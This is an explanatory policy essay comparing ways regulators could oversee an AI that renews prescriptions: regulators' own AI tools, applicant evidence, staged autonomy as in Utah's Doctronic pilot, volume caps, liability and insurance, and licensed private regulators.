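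If such a system renewed a million prescriptions a year, regulators could use AI to check it, demand better evidence from the company, relax human review in stages, limit the number of renewals, or make someone pay for any harm.

### Regulators' own AI

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). Yet the FCA proposes to raise its minimum and flat fees by only 1%. It is building an AI tool to speed up decisions on which firms may operate, and plans to use generative AI in supervision, with staff still making the decisions. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June that the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring markets that produce a billion rows of data a day. It is too early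 to say how much wrongdoing these tools would find.

American agencies have more experience, some of it discouraging. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff a language model called Elsa, which can summarise reports of side effects and help choose factories to inspect. The following month, employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes invented studies. Reviewers save little time if they have to look up every study it cites.

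Medicare began a six-state trial in January 2026 in which private companies use AI to help check requests for certain treatments. A clinician has to make each refusal, but Cigna's 1.2-second reviews show that a clinician's review can be cursory. The companies receive a share of the money they save Medicare, which gives them a reason to refuse too many requests.

For prescription renewals, a regulator's program could read every record instead of a sample. Suppose 100 of the million renewals are dangerous, and the program flags 90 of them along with 1% of the safe ones. Doctors would need 840 hours to read the roughly 10,100 flagged cases. They would have to read about 900,000 renewals to find 90 dangerous ones by random sampling.

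But only one flag in 112 would be real, so the doctors would need to stay alert through long runs of false alarms. The program would also miss anything the records left out, and it could share blind spots with the AI it was checking. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) add in *Regulating AI Agents* that overseeing agents takes technical expertise and investment that governments currently struggle to provide.

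### Evidence from the applicant

A regulator can put the burden of proof on the applicant. Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show that a new drug works before they sell it. The company pays for the trials, and the FDA checks the results. If the evidence is poor, the company loses time and sales while the agency waits. This arrangement suits evidence that is hard to produce but easy to check, such as a formal proof.

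Evidence can also be easy to read but irrelevant. Doctronic's application to Utah cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care differs from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years. The company's two founders also co-wrote the study. Mello considers the pre-launch evidence limited.

The same approach can apply to each renewal. A patient has to prove their identity and photograph the label on their medicine. Doctronic then checks Surescripts, a network that records which drugs pharmacies have supplied. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), those records don't reliably include blood tests, blood pressure or a doctor's decision to stop the drug.

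The office considered requiring either the patient's full health record or a free video appointment. It decided that Doctronic should only recommend these and record why patients decline. One reason was that a requirement could shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office also argued that the pilot's list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most. But in the same memo, it says kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

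The office proposed a firmer rule for blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. After the early refills, Doctronic would need current laboratory results on file before releasing more. A program can instantly check that a result exists and is recent. But patients who can't get tested would have to find a doctor or go without the drug, and stopping a blood thinner can cause a stroke.

### Autonomy in stages

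Utah's main safeguard is to relax human review gradually. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
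| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In return, the state suspends some of its licensing rules for the AI. The agreement lasts 12 months and may be extended once, by up to 12 more. Federal law doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

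Published accounts of the phases conflict. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would be a much stricter test. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients with one prescription each would average only 1.3 cases per drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, which would be weaker than the agreement requires.

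The agreement's early phases can't rule out uncommon errors. If doctors reviewed one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and found nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous errors could be as high as 1.2%, or 12,000 in a million renewals. If they still found nothing dangerous after 1,250 patients, it could be as high as about 0.24%. The agreement lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set a score the AI must reach before moving to the next phase.

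Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. At those rates, a million renewals would include 90,000 that the first doctor hadn't approved and 30,000 that neither had.

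Most of these disagreements probably wouldn't hurt anyone. The state said in an early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that no one had reported a serious safety incident and that the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board.

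The 97% figure still comes from a review that favored the AI. A second doctor saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a patient's failing kidneys, the doctor wouldn't have known about them and would have agreed with the AI.

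The American College of Physicians (2026) argues that agreement rates alone can't show that the system is safe to work independently. It wants independent studies of whether the AI misses important problems, and warns that doctors may trust the AI's recommendations too readily, which would also raise the agreement rate.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot in April and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. It warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

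That answer holds only for phase one. The later phases begin after a set number of patients, however little time has passed. A popular service could reach 1,250 patients within weeks, before any of them had finished a 90-day supply. An update to the AI could also make the early results less relevant, and the agreement has no provision for restarting the reviews after an update.

Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months, but Utah is already extending the approach to riskier decisions. In October it approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state's three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The slides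 include a request for the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals, so the people who approve the pilots may become the next bottleneck.

### Limits on volume

A regulator can also limit output to what reviewers can handle. In the 1980s, newspapers reported that overworked American laboratories were missing signs of cervical cancer. A technician may now examine no more than 100 smear slides a day, over at least eight hours, or nearly five minutes per slide. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases that seemed normal. Automation has loosened the limit, since a slide can count as half if software picks out the areas to inspect.

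In 2025 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's medical research, responded to AI by limiting each lead researcher to six grant applications a year. Some had submitted large numbers, including one who sent more than 40 in a single round. The cap protects reviewers' time, but it applies whether or not a machine wrote the proposals, so a researcher with seven good ideas can't submit them all in one year.

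Utah's phase three could work as a more flexible limit on volume. If a doctor can review 21,600 renewals a year and the state requires a 5% sample, each doctor can support 432,000 renewals. A million renewals would need 2.3 doctors at 5%, or 4.6 at 10%. This would limit volume only if renewals stopped whenever reviews fell behind, and the agreement has no automatic stop.

A fee on each renewal could pay for the reviewers. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, about three times the $4 that Doctronic charges for a renewal. Reviewing one renewal in ten would add $1.25 to the price of each. The state could collect that money and hire the reviewers itself, so that they wouldn't work for the company they were checking.

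Any limit also delays good renewals. Doctronic's founders argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. They cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicine as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missing medicine, including side effects and forgetting. One founder attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and even that share includes people who can't afford the drug. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, but a strict cap on renewals of low-risk drugs could still do more harm than the errors it prevents.

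### Liability and insurance

Lawmakers can leave the checking to the company and make it pay when patients are harmed. Suppose one renewal in 20,000 causes an injury that requires $500,000 in compensation. If the company has to compensate every victim, the average cost is $25 per renewal. The company would want to find the errors itself, using whatever method works best. Its insurer can also charge more if the company's safeguards are poor.

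Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, according to Medical Economics. But its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the state's slides list updated terms among the changes to the pilot. Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* that Britain's data regulator has similarly warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI acts autonomously.

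Liability works best when harm is quick and easy to trace, such as an allergic reaction to the wrong drug. Slow harm is harder for insurers to price. Suppose the million renewals go to 200,000 people, of whom 2,000 would have a stroke in a given year anyway. Because the AI keeps renewing blood-pressure drugs at doses that are too low, 100 more people have strokes. For any one of the 2,100 patients, the chance that the AI caused the stroke is about 5%. American courts usually require a patient to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 2,100 could lose. The insurer would then see no claims and have no reason to raise the premium.

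Some harm may be even harder to trace. Mello notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for visits, where they can also provide preventive care. If an AI correctly renews a patient's cholesterol drug, and the patient skips the visit and has their cancer found a year late, nobody is likely to connect the delay with the renewal.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious harm, and AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the targets. The government could revoke their licences, and would supervise a small number of regulators instead of millions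 of decisions.

A private regulator could look for slow harm even if nobody sued, perhaps by comparing the 200,000 patients with 200,000 similar people who renewed through a doctor. After one year, the 100 extra strokes would be hard to distinguish from chance, because the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 125. After three years, the 300 extra strokes would exceed the margin of about 220. But the regulator would make this comparison only if the government's targets covered long-term health.

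Companies may also prefer a lenient regulator. European medical device manufacturers have long chosen the private bodies that certify them. One such body approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence.

An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors became 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory when researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The factories also polluted less. Hadfield and Clark's proposal would keep competition between regulators, so it would lose the protection of random assignment, but the government could still recheck the regulators' work.

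### A million renewals under each arrangement

The AI could make at least four kinds of mistakes. It could renew an old dose although the pharmacy record shows a newer one. It could ignore it when a patient on a blood thinner mentions unusual bruising. It could renew metformin for someone whose kidneys nobody has tested, or keep someone on a drug for years after a better treatment becomes available.

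| Arrangement | Old dose | Ignored bruising | Missing kidney test | Outdated treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's AI | Likely | Likely, if it reads the conversation | Only if a rule requires the test | Unlikely |
| Applicant's evidence | Likely | Only if trials cover it | Likely, if the test is compulsory | Only with long trials |
| Staged autonomy | Early on, then only in the sample | Early on, then only in the sample | Unlikely | Unlikely |
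| Volume limit | Only by giving reviewers time | Only by giving reviewers time | No | No |
| Liability and insurance | If it causes a traceable injury | If it causes a traceable injury | Sometimes | Very unlikely |
| Private regulator | Likely | Likely | If the targets cover it | If it follows patients for years |

Several of these measures work better together. A compulsory kidney test gives the regulator's program a result to check, and a fee can pay for doctors to read the cases it flags. Liability gives the company a reason to prevent injuries that the program and the doctors both miss. More reviewers would help much less if the test is missing, because each would read the same incomplete file.

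Outdated treatment is the hardest of the four to catch, since every renewal can look correct when it is issued. Doctronic's agreement provides for a yearly review of clinical outcomes in phase three, but doesn't require a comparison with similar patients who see a doctor. Utah could make this comparison by randomly choosing which applicants get AI renewals first, having the others renew through a doctor, and tracking the health of both groups.
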